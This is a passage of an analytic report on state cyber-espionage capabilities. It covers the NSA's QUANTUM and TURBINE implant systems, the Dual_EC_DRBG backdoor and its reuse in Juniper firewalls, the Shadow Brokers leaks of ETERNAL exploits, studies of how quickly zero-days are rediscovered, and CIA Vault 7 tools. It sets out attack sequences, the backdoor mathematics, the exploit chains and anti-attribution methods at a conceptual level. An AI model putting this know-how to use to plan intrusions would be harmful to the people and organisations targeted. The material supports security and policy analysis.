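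Other documents support the staffing explanation. An August 2009 NSA presentation quoted by The Intercept says that "human 'drivers' limit ability for large-scale exploitation". The 2013 request includes a plan to automate operations that pass through several machines in turn, so that staff had to carry out fewer by hand. It also adds 61 military posts for work that needs physical access, which software could not take over.

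But staffing may not account for the whole gap. Some implants were probably held in reserve, and others must have ended up on machines that held nothing interesting. The Syrian beacon would presumably have counted as installed but unused during the months before it called back. Another target in the 2013 request suggests how much of the access was marginal. GENIE's managers hoped that 750 to 800 accesses would feature in finished intelligence reports, which is less than one per cent of the machines with implants and about eight per cent of those in active use.

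An agency short of operators leaves most of its implants idle and assigns its staff to the most important targets, so the shortage protects ordinary targets much more than important ones.

The request also adds $25.1 million for further "covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" and for making tools better at staying on a target's system. Techdirt treated the whole sum as a budget for buying vulnerabilities, which overstates the purchases by an unknown amount. Even the full $25.1 million was under four per cent of GENIE's budget, and the Post reported that the NSA itself designed most of the vulnerabilities it used. Another $5.5 million was for testing implants against antivirus programs and similar products before operators deployed them.

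### QUANTUM and TURBINE

The NSA tried to get round the shortage of people by automating two jobs, putting implants onto computers and controlling them afterwards.

Until then a common way to install an implant remotely had been a spam email with a malicious link. NSA staff noted in 2012 that this was working less well because people had become wary of such emails. QUANTUM, a family of techniques, removed the need for the target to make a mistake. The Intercept's account of one version, QUANTUMHAND, gives the sequence:

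1. Sensors with the code name TURMOIL watched traffic on cables and satellite links to which the NSA had access. They looked for a "selector", such as an email address or a website's cookie, that identified the target.
2. When the target tried to log in to Facebook, the sensors alerted a control system called TURBINE.
3. Within a fraction of a second, TURBINE sent data to the target's computer that appeared to come from Facebook.
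4. The computer accepted the data, and the NSA used the connection to install an implant.

Engineers call this a "man-on-the-side" attack, because the attacker can see the traffic and add to it but cannot stop the genuine reply, so his false reply has to arrive first. Few attackers could do that worldwide, since it depends on sensors and fast servers near the main internet routes. The network included NSA bases at Misawa in Japan and Menwith Hill in England, and at least five QUANTUM variants were operational at Menwith Hill by 2010. In a related technique, SECONDDATE, the NSA placed itself directly in the path of the traffic so that it could change what passed through.

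QUANTUMHAND went into operation in October 2010 after a test on about a dozen targets. Facebook told The Intercept that it had no evidence of the activity and had since moved to encrypted connections. Most websites now use encryption, which makes this kind of impersonation much harder, so the 2010 version would succeed far less often today. The attack also depended on a flaw in the target's browser or one of its add-ons, so a patched machine was safe unless the NSA had a zero-day for it.

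The technique let the NSA target people because of the access they had. One NSA employee wrote an internal post called "I hunt sys admins", about breaking into the computers of administrators at foreign phone and internet companies to reach the networks they ran. The British agency GCHQ used similar tactics against network engineers at the Belgian telecom company Belgacom. According to GCHQ's files, the operation was a success and the agency had access to the company's systems from at least 2010.

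TURBINE also controlled implants in groups. Previously, operators configured each implant and chose what to collect from each machine by hand. With TURBINE, an operator could ask for everything about a particular application, and the system would work out where the files were and which tools to use. According to The Intercept, it had been running "in some capacity" since at least July 2010. It was part of a wider programme, "Owning the Net", for which the NSA sought $67.6 million in 2013.

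The widely quoted phrase "potentially millions of implants" described how many the NSA's planners wanted to be able to manage. The largest number in the leaked budgets is the 96,000 planned for 2013. The Intercept reported that the NSA had already deployed 85,000 to 100,000 implants, but that figure probably comes from the same plan. Automation also didn't quickly close the gap between the number of machines with implants and the number the NSA used. In 2011, a year or so after TURBINE started, the NSA was using one in eight, and its plan for 2013 had that share falling slightly. TURBINE may have spread more slowly than its designers hoped, or the hard part may have been deciding what was worth collecting and then reading it, but the documents don't show which.

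American leaks are weak evidence of what other states can do, but one remark in these files is about other states. In December 2012 an NSA analyst wrote that hacking routers had been good business for the agency and its allies, but that other countries were improving and "joining the scene". The comment is informal and does not show how good the others were. Still, the analyst was in a position to know, and he had less reason than a public official to exaggerate the threat.

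### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

An attacker can also weaken a product by influencing the standard its makers follow. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. The NSA designed a method for generating such numbers, called Dual_EC_DRBG, and the American standards body, NIST, included it in a standard in 2006.

The method uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number, s. In each round it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by s and derives its next secret number from the result.

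The trouble is that P and Q may have a hidden relationship. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. He can take the point behind the output, sQ, and multiply it by d:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

That gives him the generator's next secret number, from which he can compute every later output. The generator leaves two bytes of each point out of its output, so he has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do easily. Anyone who does not know d faces a problem that no publicly known method can solve. But whoever chooses Q can choose it in a way that lets them know d.

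In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that anyone who knew a secret number, d, relating the constants P and Q in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator could predict its output after seeing a small amount of it. In September 2013 the New York Times, working from Snowden's documents, strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately built in this weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator. Nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA knows d for the standard's Q.

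Such a weakness is attractive because only its author can exploit it. The NSA called this NOBUS, "nobody but us". The Juniper case is the best public evidence against relying on it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the case from dozens of versions of the software on Juniper's NetScreen devices, which provided virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between sites.

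In October 2008 Juniper released a version that used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q. A programming error kept a second generator from running, although Juniper later claimed that this generator processed the output before anyone could see it. The release also lengthened a random value that the device sends unencrypted at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to recover the secret number. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Juniper has not explained how it generated its Q, so outsiders cannot know whether anybody held the matching d.

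In 2012 an intruder whom Juniper did not identify got into the company's source code, replaced Q with a different point for which he presumably knew d, and adjusted a self-test so that it would still pass. These changes were enough to let him decrypt VPN traffic he had recorded. The 2008 design already worked as a back door for whoever controlled Q, so he did not have to build one. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting its connections from captured traffic.

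In Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor*, the cryptographer Matthew Green compared the Dual EC weakness to a house with the plumbing and wiring already in place, where an attacker only has to change the curtains. The headline goes further than the evidence, since an intruder who could edit Juniper's source code could have added some other back door. However, that would have required much larger changes, which a reviewer would have been more likely to notice.

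Juniper found the altered code in December 2015. Its first patch restored its original Q, and the company did not promise to remove Dual_EC_DRBG until the press had covered the researchers' findings. For more than three years, Juniper had distributed the intruder's version as its official software to customers that included US government offices. No test of the devices' output could have revealed the change, because without d the new numbers looked exactly as random as the old ones.

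## The Shadow Brokers release of NSA exploits

The Juniper intruder took over the kind of weakness the NSA had counted on keeping to itself. The Shadow Brokers went further and took the agency's finished tools, publishing working exploits, the software NSA operators used to run them, and some of the operators' notes. Outsiders could run this code and see what it did, so it is much better evidence of capability than a slide or a product sheet.

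### Five releases in eight months

The Shadow Brokers first appeared on 12 August 2016, according to *The Story of Jian*, a study from the Israeli security company Check Point (Itkin and Cohen, 2021). They offered to auction "cyber weapons" belonging to the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for the makers of the hard-drive malware it had analysed in 2015. To attract bidders, they posted a free sample of tools for attacking firewalls and an encrypted archive that the winner would be able to open.

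The Shadow Brokers' auction failed. Rapid7's *The Shadow Brokers Leaked Exploits Explained* gives the asking price as one million bitcoins, which the group later cut to 10,000. Ten thousand bitcoins were worth about $12 million by April 2017, and no significant offers had come in, according to Computerworld's *Latest Shadow Brokers exploit dump poses little threat*.

Caudill (2017), a security researcher who archived the files as they appeared, counted five releases. The second was a smaller sample than the first. In January 2017 the group announced its retirement and released files that Kaspersky's antivirus software recognised as EquationDrug, a family of Equation Group malware. On 8 April it published a rambling letter to President Trump and the password to the unsold archive. On 14 April it published three more archives, which covered attacks on Windows, control of the compromised machines,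 and break-ins at companies that connect banks to the SWIFT payment network.

### How outsiders checked the files

The strongest evidence that the tools came from the NSA is a string of 16 characters. Snowden's archive included a draft manual, written in 2010 or later, that told operators to attach this string to their work with SECONDDATE, the tool for redirecting a target's web traffic. The Intercept (2016) found the same string in 14 of the leaked files. The string is the sixteen hexadecimal digits with the even ones first, so another programmer could conceivably have chosen it independently. But the manual had never been public, and a forger without it would not have known to pair that string with SECONDDATE.

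Cisco (2016) examined the leaked code and confirmed that one exploit, EXTRABACON, used a flaw the company hadn't known about. This proved that the exploit was real, but not who had written it.

JETPLOW, the firewall tool from the ANT catalogue, was also among the files. Cisco identified the leaked JETPLOW as an implant that persists on its firewalls, as the catalogue had described. Anyone could have copied the name from the catalogue after December 2013, but a hoaxer would have had to build the implant. So JETPLOW existed, but Cisco did not report finding it on any customer's firewall, and the claim that the NSA had "widely deployed" it still rests on the catalogue.

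Some of the tools reach the grade "used". An NSA presentation from April 2013 describes operators using SECONDDATE against the division of Pakistan's state telephone company that served civilian and military leaders. Operators also used it in Lebanon to infect an internet provider and extract more than 100 megabytes of data about a Hezbollah unit.

### Who took them, and from where

Nobody has established how the files left the NSA. Snowden suggested that operators had left their tools on an outside server they used to launch attacks, and that a rival had broken into it. He added that rivals had broken into such servers before, but that this was the first time one had published what it took.

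Caudill also favoured the explanation that the files came from a captured server. He argued that an insider would have had source code and training material, but he found neither in the leak. It was instead full of files that an operator would copy to a working machine. Others suspected an insider, and some named Harold Martin, an NSA contractor. Prosecutors charged Martin with keeping secret documents but not with passing them to anyone. Caudill's argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the group may have held back files that would have pointed to its source.

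The identity of the Shadow Brokers is just as uncertain. In *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, Schneier called them Russian hackers, probably affiliated with the Russian government. Many specialists agree, but no government has published proof. Some experts thought the group were native English speakers faking broken English.

The date of the theft is easier to estimate. The newest files come from about 2013, and the Windows tools had only limited support for Windows 8, which Microsoft released in 2012. If all the files were stolen at once in 2013, someone outside the NSA had the tools for about three years before the public learned of them.

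### Getting into the firewall

The catalogue's firewall implants mostly assumed that the operator had already broken in. The August 2016 sample contained some of the missing break-in tools.

EXTRABACON attacked Cisco firewalls through SNMP, a protocol that administrators use to monitor network equipment. It exploited a flaw in every release of the software for Cisco's ASA firewalls, and could give an attacker full control of the device. Fortune (2016) reported that an outside hacker soon showed EXTRABACON could switch off a firewall's password check.

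To use EXTRABACON, however, an attacker had to know a shared password and send the exploit from a network on which the firewall accepted SNMP messages, typically the one reserved for administrators. EPICBANANA, a second Cisco exploit, required the firewall's login password and an approved address, and Cisco had fixed its flaw in 2011. These conditions are demanding, but the NSA had a way to meet them because it broke into system administrators' computers, partly to get into the equipment they ran.

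EXTRABACON also had to match the target's software. When a Cisco engineer tried it on a newer firewall than the exploit supported, the device crashed, which would have alerted a real victim.

BENIGNCERTAIN worked on an older line of Cisco firewalls called PIX. The Hacker News (2016) reported that the leak included files for decrypting those firewalls' VPN traffic. Cisco had stopped supporting PIX in 2009, but in September 2016 its researchers, following up the leak, found a similar flaw in the software on its current routers. The flaw let an attacker without a password read parts of the device's memory. Other tools in the sample attacked firewalls from Fortinet, Juniper and the Chinese company Topsec.

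### The archive nobody bought

Most of the exploits in the archive that opened on 8 April 2017 targeted old versions of Unix and Linux software, and companies had long since patched the flaws. Maksym Zaitsev, a researcher who tested some of the exploits, called them obsolete but thought the NSA's ability to break in had been tremendous when they were new.

The archive also showed how the NSA had used its tools. It contained encryption keys, logs from hacked servers and a long list of compromised machines, many of them at universities and national research centres. Researchers found scripts for handling mobile-phone companies' call records and signs of an implant on a mail server used by the Russian government.

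### Remote control of Windows

The release of 14 April did far more damage. It is best known for four exploits, ETERNALBLUE, ETERNALCHAMPION, ETERNALROMANCE and ETERNALSYNERGY, which attacked SMB, the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. SMB was often on by default, and the exploits worked without the user opening an attachment or clicking a link.

Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) describes the order in which an attacker used the tools:

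1. SMBTouch, a scanner, sent the target ordinary SMB messages, worked out its version of Windows and reported which of the exploits would succeed.
2. The operator ran a suitable exploit, which gave him control of the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The exploit installed DOUBLEPULSAR, a small back door that could do little except confirm that it was there, run whatever code the operator sent, and remove itself.

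FUZZBUNCH, the program that tied these steps together, came with 13 exploits. The Norwegian security company mnemonic (2017) compared it to Metasploit, a public toolkit that security testers use. Toolkits that let users choose from a set of exploits already existed, but the NSA's included exploits for unpatched flaws.

Once inside, operators moved to DANDERSPRITZ, a second framework with dozens of modules for exploring the machine, copying data and spreading to other machines. Some modules, such as the one that collected passwords, needed full control of Windows. To get that control, DANDERSPRITZ first ran one of four further exploits. Each exploit checked whether the machine was suitable, and one looked at the date of a Windows file to see whether Microsoft's patch was installed.

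The NSA had good reason to spend effort checking in advance that an exploit would work. An exploit used on the wrong version of Windows tends to crash the machine, which may lead an administrator to investigate. The operator could then lose the target and reveal a valuable flaw.

The same caution shows in how the tools covered their tracks. According to mnemonic, they could change the timestamps on files and delete single records from a log file, which is less suspicious than leaving an empty log. Rapid7 judged that the tools generated little or no logging and were designed largely to evade antivirus software. The release also contained documentation on how to stay hidden and remove tools after use, so new operators did not have to learn this by making mistakes on live targets. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) later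 examined another component, a dashboard for operators working on a machine they had already entered.

This engineering probably separates a state from a talented individual more than any single exploit does. A lone researcher can find a flaw in Windows, but building the scanner, back door, modules and manuals, and keeping them working across a dozen versions of Windows, takes a permanent staff. The state can then use these tools in every later operation.

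The SWIFT archive is a rare record of the tools in use. It held operators' notes on break-ins at firms that handled payments for banks in the Middle East, with passwords, system configurations and a step-by-step account of the operators' actions. One of the tools, PASSFREELY, modified a running Oracle database to allow access without a login.

### What criminals did with the tools

Microsoft had patched the four ETERNAL flaws in March 2017, a month before the release, so none was a zero-day by then. Three other released exploits worked against systems Microsoft no longer supported, and Rapid7 expected these to remain effective.

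The patch protected only machines that had it installed. According to mnemonic, criminals were using the exploits to distribute ransomware on 16 April, two days after the release. DOUBLEPULSAR was on about 15,000 machines by 20 April and more than 200,000 by 25 April. Check Point put the number at over 400,000 before WannaCry struck on 12 May. WannaCry used ETERNALBLUE to copy itself from machine to machine. NotPetya, which spread around the world in June, also used some of the leaked tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars.

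The criminals needed only weeks because the leak gave them a finished exploit. The NSA had already found the flaw and made the exploit reliable, which is the slow part for a serious attacker.

### How long the Windows flaws lasted

The release also lets researchers estimate how long an agency can expect a flaw to stay secret. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, listed eight Windows exploits and checked when Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind each, using patch dates from Rapid7 and mnemonic. He assumed that the theft took place in 2012 or 2013.

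| Exploit | Microsoft's patch | Zero-day at the time of the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSEDWING | 2008 | No |
| EDUCATEDSCHOLAR | 2009 | No |
| EMERALDTHREAD | 2010 | No |
| ESKIMOROLL | 2014, after someone found it in use | Yes |
| ETERNALBLUE | March 2017, after the NSA warned Microsoft | Yes |
| ETERNALCHAMPION | March 2017, after the NSA warned Microsoft | Yes |
| ETERNALROMANCE | March 2017, after the NSA warned Microsoft | Yes |
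| ETERNALSYNERGY | March 2017, after the NSA warned Microsoft | Yes |

Of the five that were zero-days around 2013, four lasted about four years, until the NSA itself gave them up. Let p be the chance that somebody finds a given flaw and makes it public within a year, and assume that this chance stays constant. A flaw then survives four years with probability (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to the observed share gives

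(1 − p)⁴ = 4/5, so p = 1 − 0.8^(1/4) ≈ 0.054

or about 5 per cent a year. If the theft took place in 2012, the flaws lasted five years and the figure drops to 4.4 per cent.

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. One loss among five is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true loss rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent over the four years, or roughly 0.1 to 27 per cent a year. The real uncertainty is wider because the five cases are not independent. ETERNALROMANCE and ETERNALSYNERGY exploit the same flaw, and Microsoft fixed all four ETERNAL exploits with a single update. No one knows whether the stolen tools were typical of the NSA's stock, either.

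Herr, Schneier and Morris calculated a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent from the same five exploits, without dividing by time. In a footnote to their larger study, *Taking Stock*, they warned readers to treat the figure sceptically (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017).

### Two larger studies

Much better data came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which used a private source's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The report calls the source BUSBY. Over half of the flaws were still publicly unknown. Exploits lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average after discovery, with an uncertainty range of 5.39 to 8.84 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw, such as the type of software it affected, reliably predicted whether its exploit would be short-lived or long-lived.

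They also found that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year, compared with under 1 per cent within 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

The agreement between RAND's 5.7 per cent and the 5 per cent from the Shadow Brokers' files is partly luck. RAND's two figures don't fit together neatly either. If a constant 5.7 per cent of exploits stopped working each year, the average one would last about 17 years, whereas an average life of 6.9 years implies losing 13 or 14 per cent a year. One likely reason is that, as The Intercept (2017) noted in its account of the study, exploits also stop working when a company rewrites its software for unrelated reasons, which involves no discovery by outsiders. The 5.7 per cent is also a median over one-year periods that varied widely. Taking the 6.9 years at face value, an attacker with five zero-days would expect nearly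 three to survive four years, so four surviving is not surprising.

Some practitioners thought RAND's estimates of exploit lifetimes were far too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. RAND's data partly support him, because the exploits that BUSBY bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

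Herr and colleagues studied the question using defenders' data. They collected more than 2,600 flaws that researchers had reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall and ranged from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android.

That result comes from the October revision. The July 2017 version gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier soon acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that their Chrome data had wrongly included duplicates generated by Google's own testing software and repeated reports from the same person. The July abstract also claimed that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government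 might account for up to one-third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The October revision dropped the section on intelligence agencies, so that estimate should no longer be cited.

The higher rate is compatible with RAND's because the two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which people searching popular products for rewards, often with similar automated tools, found the same flaw. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. A seller to governments looks for flaws that those people miss, and Ablon and Bogart suggested the same explanation for their low figure.

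RAND's collection is the closer match for a target of a major intelligence agency, and the evidence from that period suggests that others rediscover between 5 and 15 per cent of flaws a year. That evidence predates AI systems that find vulnerabilities, and these may greatly shorten the time flaws stay secret. Neither study measured how often another spy agency secretly finds the same flaw, which is the question that most worries critics of keeping flaws secret, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

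### Chinese groups had some of the tools first

Schneier wrote in 2017 that four of the five zero-days "were never independently discovered", which was fair given what was known then. Two later investigations showed that the NSA may not have been the only one to have them.

In 2019 the American security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that a group had used a version of the DOUBLEPULSAR back door on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. The target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The group installed the back door with its own tool, which Symantec named Bemstour. Bemstour exploited the flaw behind ETERNALROMANCE and ETERNALSYNERGY, together with a second Windows zero-day that the NSA's tools did not use. Microsoft did not patch the second flaw until March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

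Symantec did not attribute Buckeye to a country. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, calls Buckeye a Chinese group, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

How Buckeye got the tool is unknown. Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye had captured the traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the exploit from that. Given the technical evidence, it considered a badly secured NSA server or a disloyal employee less likely. Buckeye never used FUZZBUNCH, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the kit. But its copy of DOUBLEPULSAR supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked one, so it was probably a later NSA version that did not come from the Shadow Brokers' collection.

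If Buckeye rebuilt the exploit from captured traffic, Schneier's word "independently" is still accurate, but his reassuring conclusion is wrong because another state had the flaw while Microsoft did not know about it. If a flaw counts as lost once any other attacker has it, three of the five Windows zero-days (ESKIMOROLL, ETERNALROMANCE and ETERNALSYNERGY) were lost within the four years. The same formula gives a loss of about 20 per cent a year instead of 5. This figure is as uncertain as the first, and the two Buckeye losses come from a single flaw. Still, an estimate based only on public discoveries can be several times too low if the question is who else can attack.

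Itkin and Cohen studied a ninth exploit, EpMe, which dates from 2013 at the latest. It is one of the four in DANDERSPRITZ that obtain full control of Windows. In March 2017, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that EpMe exploits, after the security team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, caught someone using an exploit for the same flaw. Microsoft attributed that exploit to a Chinese group known as APT31 or Zirconium.

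Itkin and Cohen found that the Chinese exploit, which they called Jian, was a copy of EpMe. Jian collected detailed information about the victim's version of Windows but used only three items of it, and it contained a configuration table that they also found in the NSA's files. APT31 had copied the engineering along with the exploit, including parts it did not need. The core of Jian dates from October 2014, and APT31 had used Jian since at least 2015. Because APT31 had both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe, Itkin and Cohen concluded that it had obtained the NSA's actual files and had not merely watched its traffic.

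These two cases are some of the best public evidence of how close other states were to the NSA in capability. Copying a tool takes less skill than inventing it, but Buckeye also paired the captured flaw with a zero-day of its own and, within six months, extended Bemstour from 32-bit to 64-bit machines, which takes a capable developer. An agency risks exposing an exploit every time it uses one, especially against a rival that records its own network traffic, so even the strongest attacker has a reason to save its best tools for important targets.

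### Deciding whether to tell the vendor

An American agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it for spying or report it to the vendor, who can then fix it for all users, including American companies. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, set up under President Obama. An agency submits the flaw, other agencies argue for using it or fixing it, and officials weigh its intelligence value against the harm others could do with it.

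The White House published the rules in November 2017, seven months after the last release. They put representatives of about ten departments and agencies on a review board, with the NSA as its secretariat. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board, because agencies may have obtained them under agreements with foreign partners or companies that forbid disclosure. Before the rules came out, the security company Pindrop had reported critics' complaint that agencies had room to avoid the process.

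How often outsiders find the same flaw matters a great deal in deciding whether agencies should keep flaws secret. The case for keeping them, as Ablon and Bogart set it out, is that fixing one flaw protects people very little if software is full of them, and a rival is unlikely to find the same flaw if they are rare. The opposing case is that even a small chance of severe harm to millions of users justifies disclosure. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rediscovery rate is as high as the first version of his paper estimated, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each more aggressively.

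It is not publicly known whether officials ever reviewed the ETERNAL flaws through this process. The NSA kept the flaws secret for at least four years before telling Microsoft in early 2017. By then, the Shadow Brokers had published a directory listing with the code names of exploits they had. The warning gave Microsoft just enough time to prepare a patch before the group released the exploits.

The risk of theft makes deciding whether to keep a flaw secret harder than rediscovery rates alone would. A rate such as 5 per cent a year treats each flaw as a separate risk, so an agency with 20 flaws would expect others to find about one a year. The Shadow Brokers obtained at least five Windows zero-days together. If an agency keeps its exploits where its operators can reach them all, one break-in or one disloyal employee can expose the entire set, even if others were unlikely to find the flaws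 independently.

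## The Vault 7 documents and how the CIA lost them

In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a disloyal CIA software developer, copied files from the network where the agency built its hacking tools. He sent them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017. Most of the published files are notes, user guides and test results that developers wrote for one another. They include few working exploits, unlike the Shadow Brokers' release, so outsiders had to judge most of the CIA's tools from descriptions. WikiLeaks and some journalists misread several of those descriptions in the first week.

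### What WikiLeaks published

WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* (2017), the statement that accompanied the first release, divides the 8,761 documents and files into 7,818 web pages and 943 attachments. The pages came from an internal site where CIA developers kept shared notes. Many were older versions of the same page, and only 1,136 were current, so the total of 8,761 makes the release look several times larger than it was.

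WikiLeaks withheld working versions of the tools. It replaced program files with printouts of their contents that could not be run, replaced archives with lists of file names, and made 70,875 redactions to hide names, email addresses and internet addresses. Later releases included some source code but were still mostly documentation. The CIA's own *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) counted 35 tools that WikiLeaks had described in detail by October 2017.

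WikiLeaks claimed that the full archive gave anyone who had it "the entire hacking capacity of the CIA", but the task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected than the rest and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the folder contained newer ones that were easier to exploit. The CIA had an interest in believing this conclusion, but the last argument is a good one, because a publisher who wanted the greatest effect would have used the newer versions.

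WikiLeaks also said that the hacking division had more than 5,000 registered users and that its development group ran about 500 projects. RAND's largest class of operation, OC5, has about 1,000 people. But the 5,000 can't be read as a count of hackers, because registered users may include managers, testers and officers who once asked for a tool.

Most of the Vault 7 tools belong in the grade "described". Some belong in a higher grade because Symantec later matched the files to Longhorn, a hacking group whose attacks it had already been tracking.

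### Tools for officers on the spot

Schulte and his colleagues built tools for, among other things, what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* calls "human-enabled operations", in which a person with access to the target's network helps with the attack. The NSA, by contrast, preferred to work remotely. The CIA has traditionally worked by recruiting people, and many of its tools are designed for cases where a recruit or an officer can reach the machine.

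| Tool | Target | Way in | Person needed near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Dining | Computers in guarded workplaces | USB stick with a decoy program | An officer or agent at the keyboard |
| Sonic Screwdriver | Apple Macs | Altered network adapter | An operator with the Mac in hand |
| DRBOOM | iPhones with iOS 7 to 8.2 | Cable from a Mac | An operator with the phone in hand |
| Weeping Angel | Some 2013 Samsung televisions | USB stick | Someone in the room |
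| CherryBlossom | Wireless routers | Altered firmware | For some models, only someone within wireless range |
| Brutal Kangaroo | Air-gapped Windows computers | Infected USB drive | An employee who does not know he is helping |

Fine Dining shows how the CIA organised such an operation. A case officer, who manages the agency's human sources, filled in a questionnaire about the target's operating system, internet connection and antivirus software, the types of file wanted, and how long someone could use the computer unobserved. Support staff turned the answers into technical requirements and configured the malware to match. The officer or agent then received a USB stick with one of 24 decoy programs, including a video player, presentation software, the game 2048 and a fake virus scanner. Anyone watching saw the decoy while the malware copied files in the background.

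The questionnaire's list of possible targets included system administrators, a group the NSA also went after. WikiLeaks reported that some CIA hackers worked out of the US consulate in Frankfurt with diplomatic passports and could travel from there to 25 European countries without further border checks. A criminal gang could copy the decoy programs fairly easily, but it could not match the diplomatic cover or the trained case officers.

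Sonic Screwdriver bypassed a Mac's firmware password, which is meant to stop anyone but the owner from starting the machine from another device. According to CyberScoop, the tool dated from 2012 and used malware stored inan adapter that connects a Mac to a wired network. It delivered other malicious code and did no spying itself. WikiLeaks released its documentation on 23 March 2017, along with documentation for several tools that infect a Mac's firmware and so survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Schneier (2017), in *Second WikiLeaks Dump of CIA Documents*, noted that some of the exploits in the release were meant for hardware that had not yet reached the customer, which makes them similar to the NSA's interdiction. Apple said it had fixed the flaws.

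Weeping Angel got the most press attention. Its project page, which the security journalist Krebs (2017) reproduced, listed certain 2013 Samsung televisions as targets. The CIA developed the malware with Britain's domestic security service, MI5. It put the television into a "Fake-Off" mode, in which the set looked switched off but recorded conversations and sent them to a CIA server over the internet. Someone had to install it from a USB stick. A person who can get that close to a television could also hide an ordinary microphone, but the television already has power and an internet connection, and its presence in a living room would not look suspicious in a security sweep.

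CherryBlossom replaced the firmware of wireless routers, mostly models for homes and small offices. Its operators could then watch the traffic for particular email addresses or devices and redirect a chosen user's browser. On some models they could install it over the wireless link. This let them reach people at home or in a hotel, where the equipment is usually cheaper and less carefully managed than at work.

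The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, concluded from the first release that people who were not already CIA targets were unlikely to be attacked with these tools. That is right for the tools in the table, but targeted attacks are more dangerous for the people they are aimed at, because an agency willing to send a person to one building can do things that no mass attack could.

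### Crossing an air gap without an agent

Brutal Kangaroo is the exception among the close-access tools, because the person who carried it did not work for the CIA. It was a set of Windows programs for getting into closed networks, and Motherboard reported that its 11 files appear to date from 2012 to 2016. The attack went as follows:

1. Operators infected an internet-connected computer inside the target organisation from a distance.
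2. An employee plugged a USB drive into that computer, and the malware copied itself onto the drive.
3. The employee plugged the same drive into an air-gapped computer, which became infected too.
4. A component called Shadow spread to other machines it could reach inside the closed network and stored the data it collected in an encrypted area of the hard drive.
5. When the drive returned to the first computer, the data went back to the CIA.

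WikiLeaks summarised Brutal Kangaroo as infiltrating a closed network "without direct access". COTTONMOUTH-I, the NSA's altered USB plug, required one person to swap a cable and another to keep a radio receiver in range, but Brutal Kangaroo required neither. It worked only if the target's staff carried USB drives both into and out of the closed network, so a site can block this route by banning such transfers and enforcing the ban. Operators also could not control when staff would move a drive.

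The method works in general. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and that researchers discovered in 2010, also spread by USB drive. There is less evidence of how well the CIA's version worked. When WikiLeaks released the manual in June 2017, iTnews' *How the CIA hacked into air-gapped networks* reported that several companies' antivirus products could detect the malware and that Microsoft had patched the flaws it used. Microsoft had fixed one of those flaws the week before the release, more than a year after Schulte took the files.

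### Hiding the author

CIA developers worked hard to prevent investigators from tracing attacks to the agency. Under their rules for writing malware, they had to encrypt the text inside a program and remove the record of when they built it. Investigators use build times to work out an author's time zone and working week. For example, tools regularly built on Sundays suggest an author in Israel, where Sunday is a normal working day.

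Marble automated part of this by scrambling the readable text in a program so that an analyst could not use its wording to link the program to other CIA tools. WikiLeaks published Marble's source code on 31 March 2017. HIVE, a system for controlling installed malware, served a related purpose. Each operation had its own innocent-looking website, so a victim who discovered one site would not expose the others. An implant that connected to the site reached the CIA's server, while an ordinary visitor saw a harmless page.

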